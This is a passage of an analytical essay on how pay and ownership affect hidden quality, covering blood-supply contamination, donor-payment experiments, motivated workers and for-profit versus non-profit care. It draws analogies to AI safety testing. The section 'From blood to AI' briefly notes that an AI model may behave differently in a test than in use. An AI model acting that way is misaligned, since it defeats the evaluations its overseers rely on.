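HIV reached the blood supply before anyone had a test for it. In the United States, it infected more than half of the 16,000 people with haemophilia and over 12,000 people who received transfusions. In Britain, more than half of those with severe haemophilia caught it, almost certainly from imported products, according to *Good Blood, Bad Blood, and the Market* (1986). The article treats this as evidence for Titmuss's view, since British volunteers' blood had been much safer than what companies sold.

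The companies' own records also give reason to distrust profit. Havighurst read internal documents from the four American firms that made clotting medicines. The first reports linking these medicines to AIDS appeared in July 1982. That December, the firms resisted a regulator's pressure to stop using plasma from groups at high risk. In January 1983 they agreed to put off an additional test until a more specific one was available. In December 1983 they agreed to propose a task force on testing, which one company's memo described as "a delaying tactic". In April 1984 one firm broke with the others and announced that it would use the test. Havighurst had worked as a legal expert for patients who were suing the firms, but quotes enough from the documents to make the delay hard to dispute.

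Havighurst doesn't think the firms wanted to hurt anyone. Under the negligence rule, a company was fairly safe in court if it did what the rest of the industry did, so each had a reason to discourage the others from doing more. Strict liability would have given each firm more reason to act alone. This explanation doesn't depend on profit, because a charity also wants to avoid lawsuits. Eckert found that agreements among three blood bank associations often set the standards of care for blood banks, too, and recommended strict liability for them as well.

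The non-profit blood banks were no quicker to see the danger. Healy examines why they and the plasma companies reacted differently to the same information in *The emergence of HIV in the U.S. blood supply*. This may be partly because blood banks depended on volunteers and didn't want to offend them with questions about sex and drugs, whereas plasma companies could turn away paid donors with less embarrassment. Titmuss had expected unpaid donors to be more honest, but he didn't foresee that organisations relying on them might be reluctant to question them.

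Public and charitable services in other countries also failed badly. France did not pay its donors, yet in 1985 its national transfusion centre kept distributing clotting products it knew might carry HIV while it used up its stock and prepared to switch to heat-treated products. A court later sent the centre's director to prison. Officials also faced accusations of delaying approval of an American HIV test until a French company's test was ready.

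The Canadian Red Cross, a charity with unpaid donors, was slower than American blood banks to test for HIV and kept supplying untreated clotting products after safer ones existed. About 2,000 Canadians caught HIV from blood or blood products, and many thousands caught hepatitis C. The Red Cross lost responsibility for the country's blood supply in 1998 and pleaded guilty in 2005 to distributing contaminated products.

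In Edinburgh, 18 people with haemophilia caught HIV from clotting medicine that the Scottish public service had made from unpaid donors' plasma. Nobody who supplied the plasma or made the medicine had a financial motive to hide anything, but each pool combined plasma from thousands of donors, so one donor who didn't know they were infected could contaminate it.

Britain's Infected Blood Inquiry included Titmuss's book in its chronology of what people knew about hepatitis. In the final report, published in May 2024, its chair, Brian Langstaff, concluded that the disaster had infected more than 30,000 people and that the authorities could largely have avoided it. He criticised the import of risky American products, as Titmuss might have. But he also blamed ministers, officials, doctors and the public blood services, which had continued to collect blood from prisoners and were late to test for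 hepatitis C.

None of these services had shareholders who could profit from unsafe blood, but they still had budgets and reputations to protect, feared shortages and didn't want to waste stock. The Institute of Medicine's *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995), an official American review, blamed weak leadership and poor decision-making in 1983 and 1984, when no person or agency could coordinate all the organisations responsible for safe blood. The Institute thought the American system dealt well with most known threats but badly with a new and uncertain one.

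### Does payment put donors off?

For more than 30 years, almost nobody offered real donors real money to test the claim that payment discourages giving. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson randomly assigned 262 Swedish students who had not given blood in the previous five years to three groups. They asked the first group to take, without pay, the health examination that new donors need. They offered the second group 50 kronor (about $7) to take it, and let the third group choose between keeping the 50 kronor and giving it to a children's cancer charity.

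| | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor or a gift to charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men | about a third | about a third | about a third |

The table shows how many agreed. For all students together, the fall from 43% to 33% could have been chance. Among women, the fall from 52% to 30% was statistically significant, and so was the rise back to 53% when they could give the money away. This would make sense if people give partly to show that they are generous, since taking the money makes the gift look less generous and giving it away undoes that.

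The result for women is weaker than it looks. Mellström and Johannesson had neither predicted a difference between the sexes nor designed the experiment to detect one. When they controlled for the women's faculty, the effect of payment was no longer significant at the usual level. Niza and colleagues report that larger studies did not find the same difference. The students also knew beforehand that the experiment was about blood donation, and they agreed to a health check, not to giving blood that day.

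*Rewarding Altruism* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2011) tested rewards on a much larger scale. Out of nearly 100,000 people in the United States, some were offered gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 at particular blood drives. The offers made people more likely to donate, with larger rewards working better, and more likely to bring others along. Some of the increase came from people who would otherwise have gone to a different drive, and donations dipped briefly after the offer ended, but the rewards still increased the total.

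Donors who received a surprise reward were less likely to give again than people who had received nothing. Lacetera and colleagues think the surprise may have weakened some people's own motivation. Titmuss may therefore have been partly right about how payment affects donors, even though the rewards brought in more blood.

*The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives* (Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, 2012) found that information, social recognition and small rewards had no effect on blood donations in Argentina. Larger rewards increased donations, with no sign that the blood was less safe. Most patients there rely on relatives and friends for blood, so there were fewer regular volunteers whom rewards might discourage.

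In 1973 an experiment by William Upton found that offering payment made people who had never given blood more likely to donate, and existing donors less likely. Macis cautions that Upton mentioned the payment while recruiting for the study, which may have affected who took part.

The rewards in the newer studies also differed from the cash Titmuss wrote about. Donors typically earned them by turning up at the drive, whether or not they gave blood, so someone who had recently visited a malaria region could say so, go home and still keep the gift card. This removed much of the reason to lie, which may explain why the American and Argentine studies found no loss of safety. Their findings do not show that cash for each accepted pint would be as safe, especially if the cash attracted very poor people.

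### Why two reviews disagree

Two reviews from 2013 came to different conclusions from this evidence. In *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim found that 18 of the 19 rewards studied among actual donors increased donations. The exception was a free cholesterol test. Niza and colleagues concluded that rewards had no effect.

The two reviews disagree largely because their methods differed. Lacetera and colleagues included non-randomised studies of existing reward schemes, such as a paid day off work for donors. They counted how many rewards worked, so a small effect carried as much weight as a large one. They had also conducted some of the studies themselves. Niza and colleagues accepted only published randomised trials that compared people with and without an offer. They found seven and could combine the results of five, none of which offered more than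 about $15. Their search ended in 2011, too early to include the Argentine trial.

The combined odds ratio was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.63), where 1 would mean that a reward made no difference. If 10% of people would give blood without a reward, a ratio of 1.22 means that about 12% would give with one, and the interval runs from about 9% to about 15%. These trials are therefore compatible with anything from a slight fall to an increase of half, and they do not establish that rewards have no effect. Using the $15 gift card from the American trial instead of the $5 one raised the combined ratio to 1.85 but widened the interval.

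The result also depends on how Niza and colleagues combined the trials. Their method allows for real differences between trials, which gives small ones more weight than their size alone would. The Swedish experiment, with 262 people, therefore had more influence than it usually would in a pool of tens of thousands. Niza and colleagues also lacked data on the people in the large American trial who received no reward, so they used the group that received a surprise reward for comparison.

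Modest rewards probably bring in more blood, since the large field trials found an increase and the combined estimate is also positive. There is less evidence on quality. Niza and colleagues found only two trials that measured it. In one, blood banks rejected 0.12% of donations at drives that advertised gift cards and 0.14% at drives that did not. In the other, lottery tickets did not affect the share of donations rejected, but a free cholesterol test slightly increased it, perhaps because the test attracted people who were worried about their health. Both trials used existing donors, while Titmuss worried mostly about the new donors that money would attract.

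### From blood to AI

The hepatitis evidence shows what can happen when someone knows about a defect and gets paid only if nobody finds it. An AI tester whose fee depended on the model passing would have the same incentive as the paid donor to hide defects. The gift-card trials suggest that paying for the work whatever its result would partly remedy this. A tester can charge a fixed fee and publish bad results, though it may still worry that the developer won't hire it again.

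Blood became safer under every kind of ownership once laboratories could test each unit. The tests work because they look for a short list of known viruses, and a virus can't behave differently because someone is testing for it. Developers have no such list of possible faults for an AI model, and the model may behave differently in a test than in use. A model is also more like a pool of plasma than a single pint, because developers run the same model for millions of customers and a fault that testers miss reaches all of them. Heat treatment makes plasma safe even if somebody was careless or dishonest earlier, but AI developers have no equivalent final step.

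Regulators of new AI models may therefore face a problem more like HIV in 1983 than hepatitis after 1990. At that stage, companies, charities and public services all waited for better evidence. The plasma firms' meetings are also a warning about agreements between competitors. AI developers could agree on a minimum amount of testing and leave each other free to do more, or they could agree that nobody will add a test until everyone does. The second agreement would protect them from comparison with a more careful rival, which could appeal to non-profits as much as to companies.

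## How pay affects people who work for a cause

The blood donation experiments are only a rough guide to how AI safety researchers behave, because giving blood takes about an hour and donors earn their living some other way, while researchers need a salary whoever employs them. High pay could lead to careless safety work by making people less willing to take trouble over work that nobody checks, or by attracting people who never cared much about safety. An employer should respond to the first problem by changing how it pays, and to the second by changing whom it hires.

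### Why a reward can put people off

Someone who takes money for helping finds it harder to show that she is generous. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Each person chooses how much of a good deed to do, a, so as to maximise (in simplified notation)

(v + wy)a − C(a) + gV − hW.

Here v is how much she values helping for its own sake, y is the payment for each unit of help, and w is how much she values money. C(a) is the burden on her in time and effort. V is how generous other people think she is once they know what she did and what she earned, and W is how greedy they think she is. The weights g and h measure how much she cares about these two opinions. Both are larger when more people are likely to hear what she did.

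Suppose volunteers spend some evenings trying to get dangerous answers out of a chatbot, and its developer starts paying them by the hour. The volunteers want to look generous but don't mind looking greedy, and they vary as much in how much they value money as in how generous they are. The table shows the average volunteer's hours per month in this invented case.

| Payment per hour | Hours out of generosity | Hours for the money | Hours for reputation | Total |
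|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 8.2 |

When volunteers are unpaid, observers attribute each additional hour of work to generosity. At a payment of 1 they attribute only half of it to generosity, and at 2 only a fifth, so volunteers have less reason to work for the sake of their reputation. A small payment therefore produces less work than no payment. It also attracts people who want the money and drives away some of the most public-spirited volunteers.

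Professional testers resemble the volunteers in the bottom row. Nobody assumes they work out of generosity, so a raise can't make them look much less generous. Bénabou and Tirole themselves stress that incentives often work well in ordinary workplaces.

Bénabou and Tirole point out that the same equation can describe self-respect, so the theory can also apply to hidden quality, such as a check that nobody sees and that can't improve anyone's reputation. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so they judge their own character partly by their past actions. A tester may stay late to rerun an odd result because she wants to keep thinking of herself as conscientious. A fixed salary doesn't weaken this motive, because she would earn the same if she went home, but a bonus for every rerun could.

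### When a fine becomes a price

Money can also change how people understand a situation. For *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher waited with any child whose parent was late. The contract didn't mention a penalty. After four weeks, six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine 12 weeks later.

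| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

One explanation is that parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a kind teacher, until the fine made her time seem like something they could buy. But this doesn't easily explain why they kept arriving late after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini had to add another rule of behaviour, "once a commodity, always a commodity", to account for that.

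The other explanation is that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they were late, not how guilty they felt. Before the fine, they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and some may have feared that the centre would exclude their child. Parents could infer from the fine that the worst they faced was a charge of 10 shekels, and they still believed this after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation. A French city later introduced fines that rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, with exclusion as a last resort, and lateness did not increase as it had in Haifa. This fits the second explanation, because parents there still had exclusion to fear, although the city had also told them how much trouble lateness caused the staff.

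The study is poor evidence about employees because the parents were customers. It is more relevant to regulation. If a government charged a small fixed penalty for skipping a safety test, both for-profit and non-profit developers might conclude that skipping it was acceptable as long as they paid.

### Care beyond what the reward covers

An employer can reward the work it sees, but hidden quality depends on what people do beyond that. Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, studied a similar problem with gifts of money. In rural Senegal, 2,058 people each played two donation games with real money, in random order. In one game, they received a private reward that grew with their gift up to a limit, beyond which giving more earned them nothing extra.

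People who gave more than the limit without a reward gave 13% less with one. The reward did not make these larger gifts more expensive, so Lancker and colleagues conclude that it made giving less satisfying. Some of the drop could have been chance, since people who give an unusually large amount in one game tend to give less in another. But the drop was largest when the rewarded game came second, which chance would not explain.

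This is good evidence that rewarding part of a good deed can weaken the rest of it. But a gift in a game is very different from a career, and there was no strong decline among people who played the rewarded game first. AI safety staff have usually been paid from their first day, so they are more like those players than like people used to giving freely.

An experiment on real work in Zambia found no such damage. For *No margin, no mission?* (2014), Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack worked with a public health organisation that trained hairdressers and barbers in Lusaka to sell female condoms and talk to clients about preventing HIV. They randomly assigned groups of neighbouring salons to one of four schemes for a year, then estimated how many condoms the stylists would have sold if they had all been on the same scheme.

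| Scheme | Estimated sales |
|---|---|
| No reward | 10,686 |
| 10% of the price | 11,938 |
| 90% of the price | 12,504 |
| A star for each sale, on a chart in the salon | 22,496 |

The money increased sales among the poorest stylists but made little difference overall, probably because the amounts were so small. A stylist on the 90% scheme had to sell 28 packs to earn 12,500 kwacha, the amount each stylist received during training to keep or give to an HIV charity. More than half of all the stylists never ordered any packs after the training.

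The researchers used the size of each stylist's gift to the charity to measure how much the stylist cared about the cause. The most generous stylists responded more strongly than the others to both the money and the stars, the opposite of what we would expect if rewards crowded out good intentions. J-PAL's *The Role of Incentives in the Distribution of Public Goods in Zambia* finds no evidence that financial rewards crowded out motivation. The stars also worked better where more nearby salons had them, which suggests that stylists cared how they compared with their neighbours.

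But the rewards depended on the number of packs sold, which was easy to count, and not on whether the stylist properly explained how to use the product. A seller in a hurry might have skipped the explanation. An AI tester who earned a star for each completed test could similarly skip work that the count didn't include.

### Who takes the job

Even if pay does not change people's motives, non-profit and for-profit employers may attract different people. Economists at the University of Bristol, including Gregg and Smith, studied this in Britain using unpaid overtime. In health, education and social care, 46% of non-profit staff worked unpaid overtime, against 29% in private companies. Among those who worked it, non-profit staff averaged 9 hours 35 minutes a week and company staff 8 hours 20 minutes. Across all staff, the average was about 4.4 hours a week in the non-profit sector and 2.4 in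 companies.

Public Finance's *Public service ethos generates hours of unpaid work* (2008) reports that, in some kinds of work, the share of people doing unpaid overtime differed by 12 percentage points between the non-profit and for-profit sectors, after allowing for differences in the workers and their jobs. In other kinds of work, the sectors hardly differed. The non-profit sector here includes state schools and the National Health Service, so the result is not specifically about charities.

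The most useful finding is that people did not start doing unpaid overtime when they left a company for a non-profit, or stop when they went the other way. Company staff who already worked unpaid overtime were more likely to move to the non-profit sector. This counts against Francois's theory that the same worker would do more in a public service because no owner would step in to fix problems. It also suggests that converting an AI company into a non-profit would not make its existing staff more careful, though it might gradually attract more careful ones.

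Unpaid overtime is an imperfect measure of dedication, because nurses in short-staffed hospitals may have little choice but to work it. If that were the reason, however, an overworked nurse should have worked fewer unpaid hours after moving to a well-staffed clinic. On average, people who moved did not change their hours.

### Ambition and service in Zambia

The strongest evidence on recruitment comes from Zambia, where the government created a new job, community health assistant, in 2010. Charities and religious groups had often relied on volunteers for this work. Officials hoped that a civil service career would attract able people but worried that it would put off those who wanted to help their neighbours. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two recruitment posters.

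In half of the country's 48 participating districts, chosen at random, the poster advertised a chance to advance to jobs such as nurse or clinical officer. In the other half, it advertised a chance to serve the community. All the recruits trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion, so any later difference in their work should reflect who had applied rather than what they expected to gain. To check this, Ashraf and colleagues gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among the benefits of the job. Recruits from the career districts put 38% more weight on career prospects when they arrived, but this difference had disappeared after training.

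The career poster attracted applicants who were, on average, more able and less devoted to helping others. But the applicants the selection panels hired were more able than the recruits from the service districts and just as devoted. They made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, 30% more women gave birth at the health centre, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower.

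Ashraf and colleagues attribute this to what able people could earn elsewhere. In the following illustration, the most devoted person gets satisfaction worth 4 from helping, and the least devoted gets none. A person applies only if the job's material benefits plus this satisfaction at least match her best alternative.

| Worth of her best alternative | Satisfaction she needs if the job is worth 6 | Satisfaction she needs if the job is worth 8 |
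|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | She doesn't apply | 4 |

Better prospects attract people who care less about the cause, such as someone with an alternative worth 8 who gets no satisfaction from helping. But the ablest applicants have the best alternatives, so they apply only if they care a great deal. With the better job, the ablest applicant has an alternative worth 12 instead of 10, and in both cases she applies only if she gets the maximum satisfaction of 4 from helping. A panel that hires the ablest applicants therefore gains ability without losing devotion, while one that picked applicants at random would lose some devotion.

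These results weigh heavily against the view that ambition drives out care. The assistants worked in remote villages, no formula tied promotion to their visits, and the researchers measured the children's health themselves. Much of the improvement was therefore in effort that supervisors couldn't easily have checked. However, the experiment changed only how the government advertised the job, so it can't show how a bonus would affect people already doing it.

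Other recruitment studies have had conflicting results. Ashraf and colleagues cite one in which higher civil service salaries attracted better-qualified candidates who were equally public-spirited. In another, by Deserranno, expecting higher earnings deterred socially minded people from a charity job that combined health promotion with selling.

The explanation also applies only if the ablest applicants could earn more elsewhere. Someone whose best alternative is worth 12 may accept an offer of 12 without caring about the cause at all. Frontier developers pay some of the highest salaries in the world, so a hiring panel there can learn little about applicants' devotion from their ability. A safety non-profit that pays less than these companies is more like the Zambian government, and could probably raise salaries without losing the people it wants.

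### Why a shared mission saves on pay

In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak show what an employer gains from hiring people who share its aims. In their model, a worker's effort determines how likely a project is to succeed. The employer can't see the effort but can see the result and pay a bonus for success.

Suppose success is worth $600,000 to a safety laboratory, and the cost of a worker's effort rises with the square of the chance of success. If the worker cares only about money, the best bonus is $300,000, which produces a 30% chance of success. If she also values success at $200,000 for its own sake, the best bonus is only $200,000, but the chance of success rises to 40%.

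A rich commercial sector reduces this saving. The motivated worker's position is worth $80,000 to her after allowing for her effort. If a company offers her one worth $125,000, the laboratory must raise the bonus to $300,000 to keep her. If the company's offer is worth more than $320,000, the laboratory would make a loss by matching it.

The case for hiring people who care is stronger when quality is hidden. If the laboratory can't tell whether the project succeeded, it can't pay a bonus for success, so the worker who cares only about money makes no effort. The motivated worker still gives the project a 20% chance of success.

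Companies can also hire people who share their mission, and Besley and Ghatak give the cosmetics firm The Body Shop as an example. The non-profit form may help because staff have less reason to fear that their employer will later abandon the mission for money. But people who joined for one mission tend to resist changes to it, including sensible ones. The model assumes that pay never alters how much people care, so it can't show whether crowding out occurs.

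### Why AI staff move

Some AI companies offer pay that non-profits can't match. EleutherAI, a non-profit that studies how AI models work, had an annual budget of under $3 million in early 2025. Staff hired away by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tripled or quadrupled their pay, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Anyone who turned down such an offer gave up at least two-thirds of what they could have earned.

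Some people accept lower pay to work for a non-profit. When OpenAI was starting as a non-profit, its co-founder Greg Brockman offered jobs to ten leading researchers for a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. The Chronicle of Philanthropy treats this as evidence that the mission attracted talent. The mission probably did attract them, but they may also have wanted to work with one another, and a fraction of a top AI salary could still be a large sum.

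Others have left frontier companies over safety. The Center for AI Safety reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports, and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

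These cases show people sorting themselves between employers, as British care workers do, but not whether money changed anyone's motives. A researcher who leaves EleutherAI for four times the pay may care about safety as much as before and think she can do more good at a large company. Coxon was evidently still worried about safety when he left Anthropic, but an employee whose concern had faded would have no reason to resign in protest, so the public would never hear about her.

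If many people followed Bengio's advice, non-profits would find it easier to hire, but the companies would lose the staff most likely to make checks that nobody rewards. Suppose half of a company's testers are like the motivated worker in the example and half care only about money. Their average chance of success is 10% on work whose success nobody can see. If the motivated half leaves, the average falls to zero. The advice is therefore risky unless managers already ignore the motivated staff, or enough departures would force the company to slow down.

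### How to measure crowding out

A study of crowding out would have to change pay without changing who does the work. Researchers could recruit AI testers with one advertisement and one salary, then randomly divide them into three groups after they had started. One group would get a higher fixed salary, another would get a bonus for each fault they found of certain listed kinds, and a control group would keep the same pay. The researchers would also plant faults of other kinds, which earned no bonus and which no supervisor appeared to be looking for. If the bonus group found fewer of these unlisted faults than the control group, the bonus might have drawn their attention to the listed ones. Some tasks should therefore contain only unlisted faults. If the bonus group found fewer faults than the control group on those tasks, or the higher-salary group found fewer unlisted faults than the control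 group, that would be much better evidence of crowding out.

The effect of profit needs a separate comparison. A firm that supplies testers to both companies and non-profits could assign them to clients at random, with the same pay and instructions. Neither their pay nor their choice of employer could then explain any difference in how carefully they worked.

The researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of testers who find a planted fault. That is probably more people than any outside testing organisation employs, though giving each person several models to examine would reduce the number needed. The study would also have to run for months, since motives may change slowly, and the researchers would have to keep track of everyone who quit. If the most conscientious testers left the bonus group, those who remained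 would look less careful even if the bonus had changed nobody's motives.

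## Hospitals, nursing homes and dialysis under different owners

Few AI testing organisations could run the experiment just described, but health care has thousands of providers and millions of patients. Companies, charities and governments have offered the same services side by side for decades, and official records show which patients fell, caught infections or died. Contract failure should be common there too, since a nursing home resident with dementia can't judge her own care.

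Yet for-profit companies provide most nursing home care, where quality is perhaps hardest to judge. According to Hansmann, they had 12% of American hospital beds in 1992, against 64% for non-profits. In nursing homes in 1985, companies had 69% of residents and non-profits had 23%. Either families weren't looking for non-profits, or they couldn't find a place in one because non-profits are slow to expand.

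The studies below compare patients to learn which kind of owner gives better care. None assigned patients to owners at random, so each has to deal with the possibility that one kind of owner had sicker patients.

### Hospitals

In 2002 P. J. Devereaux and colleagues combined studies covering about 38 million patients at private American hospitals. Adults at for-profit hospitals were 2% more likely to die than adults at non-profit ones (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 3.8%). At that rate, if 500 of every 10,000 patients died at non-profit hospitals, 510 of every 10,000 would die at for-profit ones. Worse care could cause a difference that small, but so could for-profit hospitals having slightly sicker patients whose extra illnesses weren't recorded.

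Karen Eggleston and colleagues found in 2008 that studies of hospital ownership reached different results depending on their data, period and region. Many of the studies also covered the same hospitals, so a review that pools them counts some evidence more than once. *Does Ownership Matter?* (Herrera, Rada and colleagues, 2014) reviewed existing reviews. *Comparing public and private providers* summarises the 2014 paper's findings from nine reviews of sufficient quality. For-profit providers had more deaths than non-profits and received higher payments, but the two did not differ significantly on other measures of quality or on efficiency. Neither kind of private provider differed clearly from public ones.

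Whether for-profit or non-profit hospitals look better can depend on the outcome measured. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that 6.26% of American heart attack patients at for-profit hospitals died during their first stay, compared with 6.53% at non-profits. But patients from for-profit hospitals were more likely to be readmitted within 30 days.

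Comparing the same hospital before and after a change of owner controls for lasting differences between hospitals. Joynt, Orav and Jha did this in 2014 with 237 American hospitals that became for-profit, using similar hospitals that did not convert as a comparison group. The converted hospitals' finances improved, and their death rates and measured quality did not change detectably. The main weakness of this comparison is that hospitals rarely convert by chance. A hospital that was running out of money may have cut care before the sale, which would make any harm from the new owner's cuts look smaller.

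Private equity firms are for-profit owners that buy companies, mostly with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them within a few years. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals that such firms had bought with 259 similar hospitals, using bills sent to Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older people. Relative to the other hospitals, complications acquired in hospital rose by 25.4% at the hospitals the firms had bought, falls by 27.3%, and infections from tubes placed in large veins by 37.7%.

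The increase was 4.6 extra complications per 10,000 stays (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.2), too small for a patient to notice, or a doctor who treated a few hundred people a year. The main threat to the result is that the mix of patients changed after the purchases, but patients at the purchased hospitals became somewhat younger, which should have reduced complications. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, though the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge.

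In England the question is whether a public service should buy care from companies. Goodair and Reeves estimated in 2022 that when a local health authority spent one percentage point more of its budget on for-profit providers, deaths from treatable causes rose by 0.38% the next year (95% confidence interval 0.22% to 0.55%). This is weaker evidence about ownership than it looks because the study compared areas, so it can't show whether the people who died had been treated by a company. Authorities whose hospitals were already struggling also had more reason to send patients elsewhere.

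### Nursing homes

In 2009, Comondore and colleagues combined the results of 82 studies of nursing homes. Every statistically significant measure of quality favoured non-profits in 40 of the studies, and for-profit homes in only three. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* gives the pooled results.

| Measure | Non-profit homes compared with for-profit homes | 95% confidence interval |
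|---|---|---|
| More or better-qualified staff | 11% higher | 7% to 14% higher |
| Pressure ulcers | 9% lower | 2% to 17% lower |
| Faults found by inspectors | 10% lower | 22% lower to 4% higher |
| Use of physical restraints | 7% lower | 18% lower to 5% higher |

Pressure ulcers are wounds that form when someone lies or sits too long in one position. Staff can prevent many of them by turning the person regularly, but families rarely see this care. The 9% difference is therefore about what we would expect if profit moderately lowered the quality of care that families rarely see, though residents who are harder to move get more ulcers in any home.

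Price differences complicate the comparison between for-profit and non-profit homes. Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues (2015), in *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes*, used compulsory audits of all 10,168 German homes. For-profit homes did worse in five of six quality categories but charged about 10% less, so families may have known that they were paying for lower quality. Hansmann's doubt about non-profits funded by fees concerned providers with similar prices, so the finding that cheaper for-profit homes were worse doesn't refute it.

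*Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no significant difference between non-profit and for-profit homes in Sweden. Public homes had more staff than private ones but did worse on measures of how they carried out care.

*Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality* found that, in Australian cities, residents of for-profit nursing homes had a 13% higher risk of dying than residents of non-profit homes (95% confidence interval 9% to 18%), after adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses. The two groups did not differ significantly in emergency visits or unplanned hospital stays. If the for-profit homes had neglected infections and injuries, their residents would probably have had more of both, unless staff were also slower to call for help. Frailty missing from the records could also explain the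 higher risk of death.

Earlier studies disagree about whether for-profit homes have higher or lower mortality. *Facility ownership and mortality among older adults residing in care homes* describes one from Rhode Island in which residents of for-profit homes were 58% less likely to die within six months. In another, from Illinois, for-profit homes had 3% fewer deaths, but the researchers counted only deaths inside the home, and for-profit homes were more likely to send dying residents to hospital. Any home can lower its count this way without improving its care.

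### Nursing homes under private equity

About 70% of American nursing homes are for-profit, so the more practical question may be which kind of for-profit owner is safest. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) compared homes bought by private equity firms with other for-profit homes. They excluded non-profits because these may have other aims. Their result therefore concerns the strength of the profit motive and doesn't show what changing to non-profit status would do.

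Private equity strengthens the motive in two ways. The fund's managers typically keep 20% of any gain in a company's value, and they usually sell after three to seven years, so they benefit little from a reputation that takes ten years to build. The company must also repay most of the money borrowed to buy it.

Suppose a nursing home has $10 million in revenue and $9.8 million in costs, which leaves $200,000. A fund buys it for $10 million, borrowing $7.5 million of that in the home's name at 6% interest. The home now owes $450,000 a year in interest, so it must find another $250,000 to break even. If all of that came from nursing, which is about half of the home's costs, the nursing budget would fall by about 5%. These figures are invented, but the Carlyle Group's purchase of the HCR ManorCare chain in 2007 followed the same pattern. Carlyle paid about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it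 borrowed, and four years later sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion. ManorCare then had to rent the homes it had owned. It could not keep up with the rent and entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018.

Gupta and colleagues studied 1,674 homes that changed hands in 128 such deals, and 4.2 million Medicare patients, most of whom came for a few weeks after a hospital stay. In a simple comparison with the trend at other homes, the death rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points after the purchases. But the purchased homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, with less dementia and depression, so deaths should have fallen if care had stayed the same.

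To deal with this, the researchers relied on people's tendency to choose a nearby nursing home. Half of the patients lived within five miles of the one they went to. A patient whose nearest nursing home is owned by private equity is more likely to go there, for a reason unrelated to her health.

Of the half of patients in the study who lived nearer to a private equity home, 24% went to one, compared with 4% of the half who lived farther away. In two similar groups of 1,000 patients, that is a difference of 200 people. If 184 people died in the nearer group and 180 in the farther group, those 200 extra stays would account for 4 extra deaths, an increase in risk of 2 percentage points. These death counts are invented, and the real calculation also compares each home with itself before the purchase, but the logic is the same.

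The estimated increase in mortality was 1.95 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 3.3. About 18% of patients died during their stay or within 90 days of leaving, so this is a relative increase of 11%. Over 12 years it would amount to about 22,500 additional deaths.

The method fails if people who live near private equity homes would have died more often anyway. The two groups were almost identical in age, sex and recorded illness. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if each purchase had happened three years earlier, they found no significant effect on deaths. They could not rule out that the firms chose homes that would respond unusually badly to a purchase, so a home picked at random might not see the same increase in deaths. Gupta and colleagues also cite more favourable research. A study of five chains in Ohio found little sign that quality fell,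 though it did not look at deaths. During the COVID-19 pandemic, private equity homes did as well as others or better.

The staffing changes closely fit the idea of hidden quality, because the owners cut work that was counted less strictly. Time per patient from nursing assistants and licensed practical nurses, who do most of the washing, lifting and feeding, fell by about 3%, while time from registered nurses rose by 10%. Registered nurses cost more, but regulators watch their numbers closely, and a home needs enough of them to receive Medicare money. In relative terms, deaths rose most among the healthier patients, who depend more on everyday attention than on skilled medical care.

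### Dialysis clinics bought by chains

People whose kidneys have failed need dialysis, in which a machine cleans their blood, usually three times a week for three or four hours. In the United States, Medicare pays for most patients' treatment. Two companies, DaVita and Fresenius, own over 60% of the clinics, many of which used to be independent. *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance* (Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues, 2019) compares more than 1,200 independent clinics before and after large chains bought them between 1998 and 2010.

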